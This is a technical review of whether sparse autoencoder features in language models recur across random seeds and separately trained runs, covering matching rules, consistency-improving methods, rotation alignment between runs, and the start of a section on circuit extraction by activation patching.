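The pairing rule made little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents was essentially the same when they used nearest neighbours instead. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that 97.8% of the SAE latents that matched under either rule matched under both.

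The threshold probably matters more. The similarities in Paulo and Belrose's data form a high and a low cluster, so a cut-off between them is reasonable. However, latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, barely above the threshold. Many of these pairs must be close to it, so a slightly different threshold would change the count.

### Nine autoencoders on one Pythia layer

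Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. These were TopK SAEs, which set the number of active latents directly instead of using a sparsity penalty:

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d

TopK keeps the k largest entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. The first two SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

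When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, some of the other latents had a match in the new ones, but about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1% would have had no match, so some latents must be far more reproducible than others. As the number of SAEs grew, the share of latents without a match fitted a curve that levels off above zero significantly better than one that falls to zero, although nine SAEs are too few to say where it levels off.

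Rarely active latents were the least likely to have a match, and the most active ones tended to have a match in all eight other SAEs. But frequency doesn't fully explain which latents matched, because a significant number of unpaired latents were active more often than the average latent with eight matches.

Unpaired latents can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to explain each latent from examples, then tested how well the explanation predicted which texts would activate it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Latents with matches in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to fragments inside words.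 A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never find this pattern in the model's activations.

The match rate also depended on how Paulo and Belrose trained the SAEs. It fell when they used a larger dictionary or allowed more latents to be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was fairly constant across Pythia's middle layers, but lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 sparsity penalty (on the sum of the activations) shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs.

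One possible cause of the mismatch is feature absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for the word "lion", takes over cases that a more general latent, such as one for words starting with L, should also cover. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because longer training tends to increase it but made the SAEs agree more.

On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the shared fraction was 30%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. The comparison with Pythia changes both the model and the dictionary, so it can't show which one matters. Gerasimov and colleagues found few highly unstable latents in Gemma 2 2B, which is more than ten times the size of Pythia-160M. This suggests that a larger language model doesn't by itself make SAEs less consistent.

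### Ninety-six autoencoders on one GPT-2 layer

With nine SAEs, it is hard to tell whether a latent recurs half the time or a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on one billion tokens. They fixed the order of the data, so the SAEs again differed only in their starting weights.

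For each latent in one anchor SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The latent's reappearance rate is this count divided by 95, so a latent with a match in 76 SAEs has a rate of 0.80. The average rate was about 0.75, but many latents recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

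Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They report 52% of latents as stable and 10% as unstable in one table, and 45% and 8% in another with nearly identical settings. The unstable share fell early in SAE training but was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

As a control, they trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The stable share was far smaller across a wide range of thresholds, so the high reappearance rates in the trained model don't come from the matching procedure alone. Explanations of the untrained model's latents could still score well, so a high-scoring explanation is not evidence that a latent would recur.

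The stable and unstable latents in the trained model also responded to different kinds of patterns. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 11.3% of the explanations for stable latents and 38.9% of those for unstable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of the explanations for stable latents and 4.1% of those for unstable ones. One stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, while one unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro".

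Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by removing randomly chosen ones from the reconstruction. A stable latent is active on 0.44% of tokens on average and an unstable one on only 0.18%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the damaged reconstruction replaced the original residual stream. Part of the gap may be due to activation size, since stable latents more often have very large activations. Even so, an average over all latents overstates seed dependence for someone who wants to explain most of what the model does.

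### Why one study finds 42% and the other 75%

The average reappearance rate is also the share of latents that one would expect to match in one other SAE. It is therefore the same kind of quantity as Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies differ in almost every setting:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP layer | Residual stream at layer 7 |
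| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens for each SAE | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Pairing rule | One-to-one | Nearest neighbour |
| Share matched in one other SAE | 42% | About 75% |

Several of these differences can't explain much of the gap. Both studies found that the pairing rule hardly matters. Longer training makes SAEs agree more, so the difference in training tokens should have given Paulo and Belrose's SAEs the higher agreement. The language model and dictionary size are also unlikely explanations, because Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M (a version trained on deduplicated text). At layer 7, 57% of those latents were stable. Each stable latent has a rate of at least 0.95, so the average rate was at least 0.54, even if no other latent ever matched.

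The encoder requirement is a more likely cause. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports match rates with and without it for SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. In one set of SAEs, about 50% of the live latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only about 35% passed a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's. In another set, the figures were just under 10% and under 2%. If the strict rule removed about a third of the matches on GPT-2, as in the first set, the 75% would fall to roughly 50%.

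The remaining gap may come from the activations. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs on MLP outputs agreed more than SAEs on the residual stream in GPT-2, but not in Pythia, so the effect of location depends on the model. Applying both matching rules to both sets of SAEs would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of rule, and would require no new training.

### What the disagreement shows

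Paulo and Belrose think their results count against a universal list of the features a model actually uses, which many researchers hope an SAE can provide. They recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide the activations into categories, which may themselves divide into finer ones.

Their more modest mathematical explanation is that the SAE's training loss is not convex, so it can have many local optima, solutions that no small change to the weights would improve. Different starting weights can lead to different optima. The TopK function is also discontinuous, which may make the problem worse. But an optimiser can reach different solutions even when a correct one exists, so disagreement between SAEs doesn't by itself show that the model has no definite set of features.

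Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, trained SAEs on artificial activations generated from a known set of features. They measured agreement by average cosine similarity under one-to-one matching. When the SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features, their average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but their similarity to each other was only 0.77, because the extra latents gave each SAE several acceptable ways to represent the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, similarity between SAEs fell to 0.60, since no SAE could represent all the features. Two SAEs trained on a real model might therefore disagree because each finds a different subset of the model's features.

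Two SAEs can also disagree when they represent the same information in different coordinates. Suppose some of the activations vary within a plane. The latents of SAE A point in the directions 0°, 120° and 240°, and those of SAE B in the directions 60°, 180° and 300°. Each SAE can reconstruct any vector in the plane exactly, using at most two latents. But every latent in A is 60° from its nearest neighbour in B, a cosine of 0.5, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both SAEs capture the same plane.

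Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2 is of this kind. They tested the idea on artificial data in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The subspaces these latents covered were still much more similar across SAEs than a random baseline.

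For GPT-2 itself, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the decoder vectors of the stable and unstable latents effectively use. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where each pᵢ is a singular value of the matrix of decoder vectors divided by the sum of its singular values. If the vectors spread evenly over r perpendicular directions, the effective rank is r. It was 59–65% of the stream's 768 dimensions for the unstable latents and about 80% for the stable ones. They also found that the main directions of one SAE's unstable latents captured the variation among another SAE's unstable latents almost as well.

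This result is less striking than it would be for a plane, because the subspaces have about 450 to 500 dimensions (59–65% of 768), and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably even if they were unrelated. In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of latents it labels unstable that really are, was around 0.7. It performed almost as well on SAEs it hadn't trained on, so unstable latents tend to lie in the same region in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent arises from a choice of coordinates.

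Some of the explanations fit this account. For example, one unstable latent responded to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of". An SAE with too few latents has to group rare word fragments together. As with neurons that respond to several features, another seed could group them differently, even though the language model represents the fragments the same way.

An SAE's training goal also affects how much its latents vary across seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three types of SAE on GPT-2 small. The ordinary type, which reconstructs a layer's activations, learned similar latents with different seeds. The second type, which only had to preserve the model's final predictions, learned quite different ones. The third type, which also had to reproduce the activations of later layers,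 again learned similar latents across seeds. Braun and colleagues interpret this to mean that many different sets of features can produce the same predictions by different routes through the network. The disagreement between the prediction-only SAEs therefore reflects their loosely specified training goal more than it reflects GPT-2.

### The case for consistency as a training goal

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should measure consistency whenever they train SAEs and choose methods that improve it. If every new SAE has different latents, researchers have to interpret each one from scratch and cannot easily replicate a circuit made of its latents. Consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders can't check an explanation against the data.

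Song and colleagues also argue that consistency is achievable. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity under one-to-one matching of decoder vectors was about 0.80. This can't be compared with 42% or 75% because it is an average similarity, not a share of matching latents. As with the average stability of attention heads, the same average could arise whether all the pairs passed a threshold of 0.7 or only half did. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result.

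Song and colleagues base their theoretical argument on a known theorem about sparse representations. Suppose that no two different combinations of k latents in a dictionary produce the same vector. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both rebuild a sufficiently varied dataset exactly, using k latents at a time, they must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their latents. The dataset in the theorem contains k·C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Even with only two of 16,384 latents active at a time, that is about 36 quadrillion examples, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. A smaller dataset might be enough in practice, but the theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. The theorem therefore shows that consistency is possible in principle, but doesn't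 guarantee that TopK training will produce it.

The studies differ on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK SAEs above standard ones with an L1 penalty, but Paulo and Belrose find the reverse, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. One reason may be that Song and colleagues average over all latents. Their standard SAE had a larger proportion of rarely active latents, which lowered its average. Song and colleagues also attribute the 30% overlap on Llama to standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose obtained it with TopK SAEs.

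Some researchers object that a single SAE can be useful without being reproducible. Song and colleagues agree when the SAE is used for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need evidence that the latents are stable. This distinction is reasonable, but stability alone is a poor target because a very small dictionary could be highly consistent and still miss most of what the model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends reporting stability across seeds together with reconstruction loss, duplicate latents and dead latents (those that never activate).

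### Ways to make autoencoders more consistent

One option is to change how the SAE enforces sparsity. These are Gerasimov and colleagues' results for four types with 16,384 latents each, at layer 7 of GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
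| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. In this comparison, the SAE types that reconstruct the activations better have fewer stable latents. But the difference in reconstruction doesn't fully explain the difference in stability. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents per token explains about 86% of the variance, and 62% of its latents are stable. An L1 SAE also explains about 86% of the variance and 76% of its latents are stable, but it uses 91 active latents per token.

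Another approach constrains the weights. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to be exactly 1. To see why, suppose that one latent with no bias has to rebuild an activation a·d, where d is its decoder vector and a is a positive number. The encoder vector e gives the latent an activation of a(e · d), which is correct only if e · d = 1. During training, the program adjusts a free vector z and computes the encoder vector from it:

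e = z + [(1 − z · d) / ‖d‖²] d

On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average similarity between the decoder vectors of different SAEs. It also nearly eliminated dead latents, which made up about 20% of latents in the smaller standard SAEs that Brzozowski and Chung trained. The data has little influence on a dead latent, so having fewer of them may explain some of the gain in similarity.

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared weights of the SAE. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that counted as shared under their strict rule from under 2% to about 35%. It also made roughly 90% of the latents collapse, in one comparison reducing the live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary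 size. Training an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents could test this.

Comparing seeds isn't a fair test when SAEs are trained together or share a starting point. Mutual Feature Regularization trains two SAEs together and penalises differences between them, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Archetypal SAEs tie each latent to typical examples from the data, but Brzozowski and Chung say the reported stability comes from giving the SAEs the same starting clusters. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, has a similar problem. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers match latents between its layers.

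Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that had recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires training several SAEs to get one. Some of the selected latents became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that directions that vary with the seed can still help an SAE rebuild the activations.

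## Comparing features between separately trained models

Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so researchers compare their SAE latents in one of two ways. They correlate the latents' activations on the same text, or they fit an alignment map that translates one model's activations into the other's and then compare the latents' directions.

Two SAEs trained on the same model run already differ in many of their latents, so the model's seed accounts only for the further drop in similarity when the SAEs are trained on different runs.

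### Correlating latents on the same text

In an early comparison of this kind, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*) trained SAEs on two one-layer transformers with different random seeds, ran both models on the same text and correlated the activations of the latents. The latents of one run generally had closer counterparts in the other run than its neurons did. We would expect this if both runs learn similar features but spread them differently over their neurons. The comparison probably favours latents somewhat, because a dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons, so each latent has more possible matches.

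Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, used the same idea with separate controls for the model and the SAE. They mainly compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model of similar size that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads. For the model control, they compared two Pythia runs with different starting weights and data order. For the SAE control, they trained a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia run.

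They put an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer and recorded its activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they then found the highest Pearson correlation with any latent in any layer of the other model. As a baseline, they repeated the search against random SAEs with the same number of latents and the same sparsity.

| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
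|---|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia run | SAE training | 0.806 |
| Two Pythia runs | SAE training and the model's seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | All of these and the architecture | 0.681 |
| Pythia and random SAEs | No real correspondence | Just under 0.2 |

The average correlation between two SAEs trained on the same model run is 0.194 below a perfect 1. Changing the model's seed as well lowers it by another 0.081, so about 70% of the shortfall between two runs is also present when only the SAEs differ. If the random baseline is 0% and the single-run average is 100%, the average across two runs is about 87%. These averages suggest that changing the model's seed has a modest effect on the features an SAE finds, but they don't measure what share of latents recur.

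The result held when Wang and colleagues changed the SAEs, the text and the size of the models:

| Setting | SAEs on one run | Two runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.081 |
| Twice the L1 penalty | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.067 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.062 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.046 |
| Text from OpenWebText | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.031 |

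The difference was smallest for the largest models, but the second of these is an earlier release of Pythia-2.8B, labelled v0, which may differ from the first in more than its seed. Larger models also have more layers to search, so some of the higher correlations could come from having more candidates. The lower agreement between TopK SAEs is consistent with comparisons of SAEs on a single model by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues.

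An average also doesn't show which latents are responsible for the drop. Wang and colleagues calculated the change for each latent in the Mamba comparison and found that over 60% of Pythia latents had a best correlation in Mamba within 0.05 of their best correlation in the second Pythia run. They don't report this calculation for the two controls. Subtracting each latent's best correlation within one run from its best correlation across runs would show whether the latents that fail to recur in a new model are mostly ones that a new SAE would have missed anyway.

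### Why a low correlation can hide a shared feature

The latents with correlations near 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a digit, a suffix or a punctuation mark. Latents for broader themes typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each latent from the examples that activated it most strongly, and simpler latents tended to have better matches in both the second Pythia run and Mamba. Correlations were also lower in later layers, where features tend to be more complex.

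Part of this pattern comes from the score itself. Suppose two latents are active on the same 10 tokens in a text of 1,000. The first has an activation of 4 on five of them and 1 on the other five, and the second has the reverse. Their correlation is only 0.47, although a researcher reading the examples might well give both latents the same description. This kind of mismatch is less likely between latents that respond to one word than between latents that respond to a theme with many degrees of relevance.

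In one low-scoring pair, the Pythia latent responded to particular kinds of intellectual work, such as hymns and treatises, while its best match in Mamba responded to long words connected with books, videos and events. These might be two versions of one feature or two related features, and the correlation is not enough to tell which. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation.

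Wang and colleagues conclude that they can't identify any feature that belongs to only one of the two architectures. They add that crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for two models, may also represent a shared feature as two separate ones. A threshold on correlation therefore probably undercounts complex features that recur. One way to check would be to count how often two latents are active on the same tokens, regardless of how strongly.

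### Whether features keep the same relations to one another

Two runs could also arrange their features similarly. Other researchers have found latents for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, for example. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for such arrangements more generally. They paired latents by activation correlation and then compared the decoder vectors of the paired latents with two measures that don't require common coordinates:

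- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of variation in each set of decoder vectors, then finds linear combinations of them that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs. The score is the average of these correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the latents within each model and calculates the rank correlation of the two lists.

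Lan and colleagues' main experiments compare different models, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, rather than repeated runs of one model, but they still show how the similarity measures behave. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. RSA was only 0.195, although the shuffled value was close to zero.

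A rotation preserves every distance, so RSA would be 1 if the two sets of decoder vectors differed only by a rotation. SVCCA also allows directions to be stretched and mixed. Given the gap between the two scores, these two Gemma models seem to share some of the arrangement of their features, but one rotation would not be enough to align them.

Groups of related latents often scored higher than the dictionary as a whole. Between two middle layers of the Pythia models, 24 paired latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Shuffled pairs scored only 0.05 for the 228 latents related to time, which shows that small groups score higher by chance. In a comparison of Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly higher than the scores for shuffled pairs (p = 0.07).

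Lan and colleagues calculated these scores after discarding pairs whose strongest tokens were mostly punctuation, spaces or similar items, pairs that had no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, so the scores don't measure what fraction of features two models share. The 20% doesn't measure it either, because the filtering removed punctuation latents, which Wang and colleagues found were among the best matched by activation.

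Two models may detect the same features but arrange them differently relative to one another. Lan and colleagues mention that a set of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could score just 0.03 on SVCCA, which measures how similar the arrangements are.

### Fitting a rotation between two runs

For two runs of the same design, researchers can try to find the rotation directly. Let X be a table of run A's activations, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and let Y be the corresponding table for run B. First subtract each column's average. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that brings Y as close as possible to X while preserving all lengths and angles:

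minimise ‖YR − X‖² subject to RᵀR = I

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. A matrix that satisfies the condition is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Expanding the square gives

‖YR − X‖² = ‖Y‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(RᵀYᵀX)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes tr(RᵀYᵀX) as large as possible. To find it, write YᵀX as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ZS), where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity. This gives the solution:

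R = UVᵀ

As an invented example, suppose two runs have only two coordinates and give these activations for four tokens:

| Token | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| although | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| seven | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| moss | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The matrix YᵀX has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), and its singular values are 8 and 2. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives R, which has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying run B's vector for "Paris", (0, 2), by R gives (2, 0), which is the vector for "Paris" in run A. The vectors for the other three tokens also match exactly after the rotation. A latent that detects "Paris" might have the direction (1, 0) in run A and (0, 1) in run B. The cosine similarity of these directions is 0 before the rotation and 1 after it.

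If run B represented "seven" and "moss" three times as strongly, no rotation would fit exactly, because a rotation can't stretch one direction more than another. A general linear map can, but that flexibility can also create false agreement. With fewer tokens than coordinates, it can usually fit even unrelated activations perfectly. A fitted map is therefore more convincing if it also works on new text.

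### Nine runs of Pythia-70M

McCann (2026), an independent researcher, applied this method to nine Pythia-70M seeds in the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann compared the first seed with each of the other eight at seven points along the residual stream, which has 512 coordinates in this model.

McCann first applied the reference run's SAE directly to the other runs' activations and measured the explained variance:

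explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is the true activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ is the average of all the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always outputting x̄ scores 0, and an SAE that does worse than x̄ gets a negative score. For example, if x̄ is zero and every reconstruction is as long as the true vector but perpendicular to it, the squared error is twice the squared length of x, so the score is −1.

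McCann then fitted a rotation for each pair of runs at each point and tried the same SAE again. The ranges below are for the averages at the seven points:

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activations in two runs | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |

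Without the rotation, the SAE did worse than a constant at every point from the end of the model's third layer onwards. This alone isn't evidence that the runs have different features, since their coordinates are arbitrary.

The correlations in the table come from a single SAE, so disagreement between SAEs can't explain why they are low. McCann ran the SAE on the reference run's activations and on another run's rotated activations, then correlated each latent's activations across the two runs. Even a correlation of 0.44 means that a latent's activations in one run account for only about 19% of their variance in the other.

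McCann concludes that a rotation explains most of the difference between the runs and leaves a small remainder. That conclusion fits the explained variance well but not the latents, most of which had a correlation below 0.5 at nearly every point even after the rotation.

The two measures can differ because a few directions may account for most of the variance. If 95% of the variance lies in 10 of the 512 directions, an SAE can score 0.95 by getting those 10 right, even if it gets everything else wrong. In McCann's control, which used a tiny model trained to match brackets, random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations still had an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. So an SAE can reconstruct vectors with the right overall spread even when they contain none of the model's features. The Pythia results have no such control, so their scores of 0.85 to 0.99 are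 better evidence that the runs' activations have a similar overall shape than that their features match.

The latent correlations are also hard to compare with the 0.725 that Wang and colleagues found for two Pythia-160M runs. They searched nearly 295,000 latents for each best match, whereas McCann compared each latent only with itself across runs. If a run splits a feature between two latents' directions, McCann's score will drop, but a search might still find a good match. McCann also trained the SAE on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens for about 4,096 latents. With only 16 distinct tokens per latent, many of the latents may be poor estimates of any feature. The 15–51% is therefore the share that recurs under an unusually strict pairing rule, and possibly with a weak SAE.

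### How random the rotation is

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from rotations chosen uniformly at random. One piece of evidence is their distance from the identity matrix. For an orthogonal matrix with d coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so in 512 dimensions the expected distance is about √1024, or 32. The average distance in the Pythia comparisons was 31.99. The eigenvalues also had the distribution expected for random rotations.

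These tests can't establish that the rotation is random, because both depend only on its eigenvalues (the trace is their sum), and quite different matrices can have the same eigenvalues. For example, a matrix that shifts each of the 512 coordinates by one place has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues, yet it only renumbers the coordinates. McCann ruled out simple renumbering with a separate test, but the rotation could still be such a shift in a different set of axes. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the preprint, McCann lists the claim that the rotation is random among those that most need outside scrutiny.

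The rotation between runs plausibly looks random, because the starting weights are random and favour hardly any directions in the residual stream. For studying recurrence, the large difference between the runs' coordinates matters more than whether the rotation is exactly uniform.

Coordinates can also change within a single run. McCann compared step 3,000 of one Pythia run with its final step, 143,000, at one layer. The explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, and the rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81. Even with the rotation, the fit is worse than between the finished runs, which could mean that the features themselves changed during training. But this is only one pair of checkpoints, and McCann warns against relying on it.

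A stronger test of the alignment would be to check whether intervening on a matched direction has the same effect in both runs. McCann built three steering vectors, directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from contrasts such as positive and negative sentences. Adding them to another run without rotating them changed its predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure is KL divergence, which shows how much the predictions changed, not which way. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first, but doesn't report trying this on Pythia.

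### Why the raw decoder vectors seem to match

One of McCann's results conflicts with the rest. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each run and compared the decoder vectors without rotating them, at least 98% of the latents in the middle of the network had a match with a cosine above 0.5. On Pythia, the best cosine averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann attributes this to the two SAEs' decoders lining up while their encoders read from rotated coordinates.

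A sparse autoencoder's decoder vectors are directions in the same residual stream that its encoder reads. If run B's activations are a randomly rotated version of run A's, the decoder vectors learned from them should be rotated too, and should match run A's no better than random directions do. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The closest of 4,096 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with it, and a cosine of 0.5 would be 11 standard deviations above the mean. Clustering among the real decoder vectors wouldn't improve the match, because the rotation would move the clusters as well.

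The SAEs most likely started from the same random weights. If an experimenter resets the random seed to the same value before training each SAE, both decoders begin with identical vectors. The short training may then have moved these vectors only slightly, while the encoders adapted to each run's activations. The SAEs could still reconstruct activations reasonably well, because 4,096 random vectors in 512 dimensions provide many ways to approximate any activation. This would also produce the pattern McCann describes, in which the decoders match but the encoders fail on another run.

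This is an inference from the numbers, because the preprint doesn't state the SAEs' seeds or how their weights were initialised. McCann has released the code, so other researchers can check whether the SAEs shared a starting point. They could also check whether matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. The most direct test would be to retrain the SAEs with different seeds. If the inference is right, the average best cosine should fall from above 0.9 to roughly 0.16.

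Published SAEs can have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose report that Gemma Scope used a single starting seed. McCann cites Gemma Scope among the sources of high decoder similarity and argues that research on shared features relies almost entirely on this measure. McCann wrongly includes Lan and colleagues in this criticism, since they paired latents by their activations.

Pairing latents by activation avoids false matches between SAEs that were trained on different models but started from the same initialization. Both SAEs may retain the same initial vector, but the two models' coordinates are unrelated, so that vector corresponds to unrelated properties of the text and the two latents will usually be active on different tokens. Comparing directions after a fitted rotation also gives some protection, since the rotation would separate vectors that matched only because of the shared initialization.

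McCann's reconstruction scores and latent correlations don't depend on the decoder match, because each uses one SAE for both runs. A simple control for studies that compare decoder vectors directly would be to train two SAEs from the same starting weights, one on a run's real activations and the other on a randomly rotated copy. Both SAEs would be trained on the same features in unrelated coordinates, so any match between the raw decoder vectors above chance would have to come from the shared starting weights.

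## Comparing circuits for language tasks across runs

An induction head has a single function that researchers can test for directly. Most language tasks need several kinds of head working in sequence, so researchers have to compare whole circuits to find out whether two runs solve a task the same way. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small.

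### Extracting a circuit

Programs that search for circuits treat the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Researchers measure a node's importance by activation patching, which takes three passes through the model:

1. Process the original sentence and store every node's output.
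2. Do the same for an altered sentence with the opposite answer, such as one ending "Mary gave a drink to".
3. Process the original sentence again, but replace one node's output with its output from the altered sentence.

They then measure how far the prediction has moved towards the altered sentence's answer. Suppose "Mary" scores 3 points more than "John" on the original sentence and 3 points less on the altered one, a change of 6 points. If patching one head alone reduces the lead from 3 to 1, that head produces 2 of the 6 points, or a third of the full change.

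To patch an edge, researchers change only what one later node reads from the earlier node. A program called ACDC goes through the edges in this way and removes those with little effect on the output. Each test needs its own pass through the model, which makes ACDC slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. The score for the edge from node u to node v is

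(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and altered sentences, xᵥ is the input of v, and L is the measure of performance. The estimate is exact only if L changes linearly between the two sentences. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between them.

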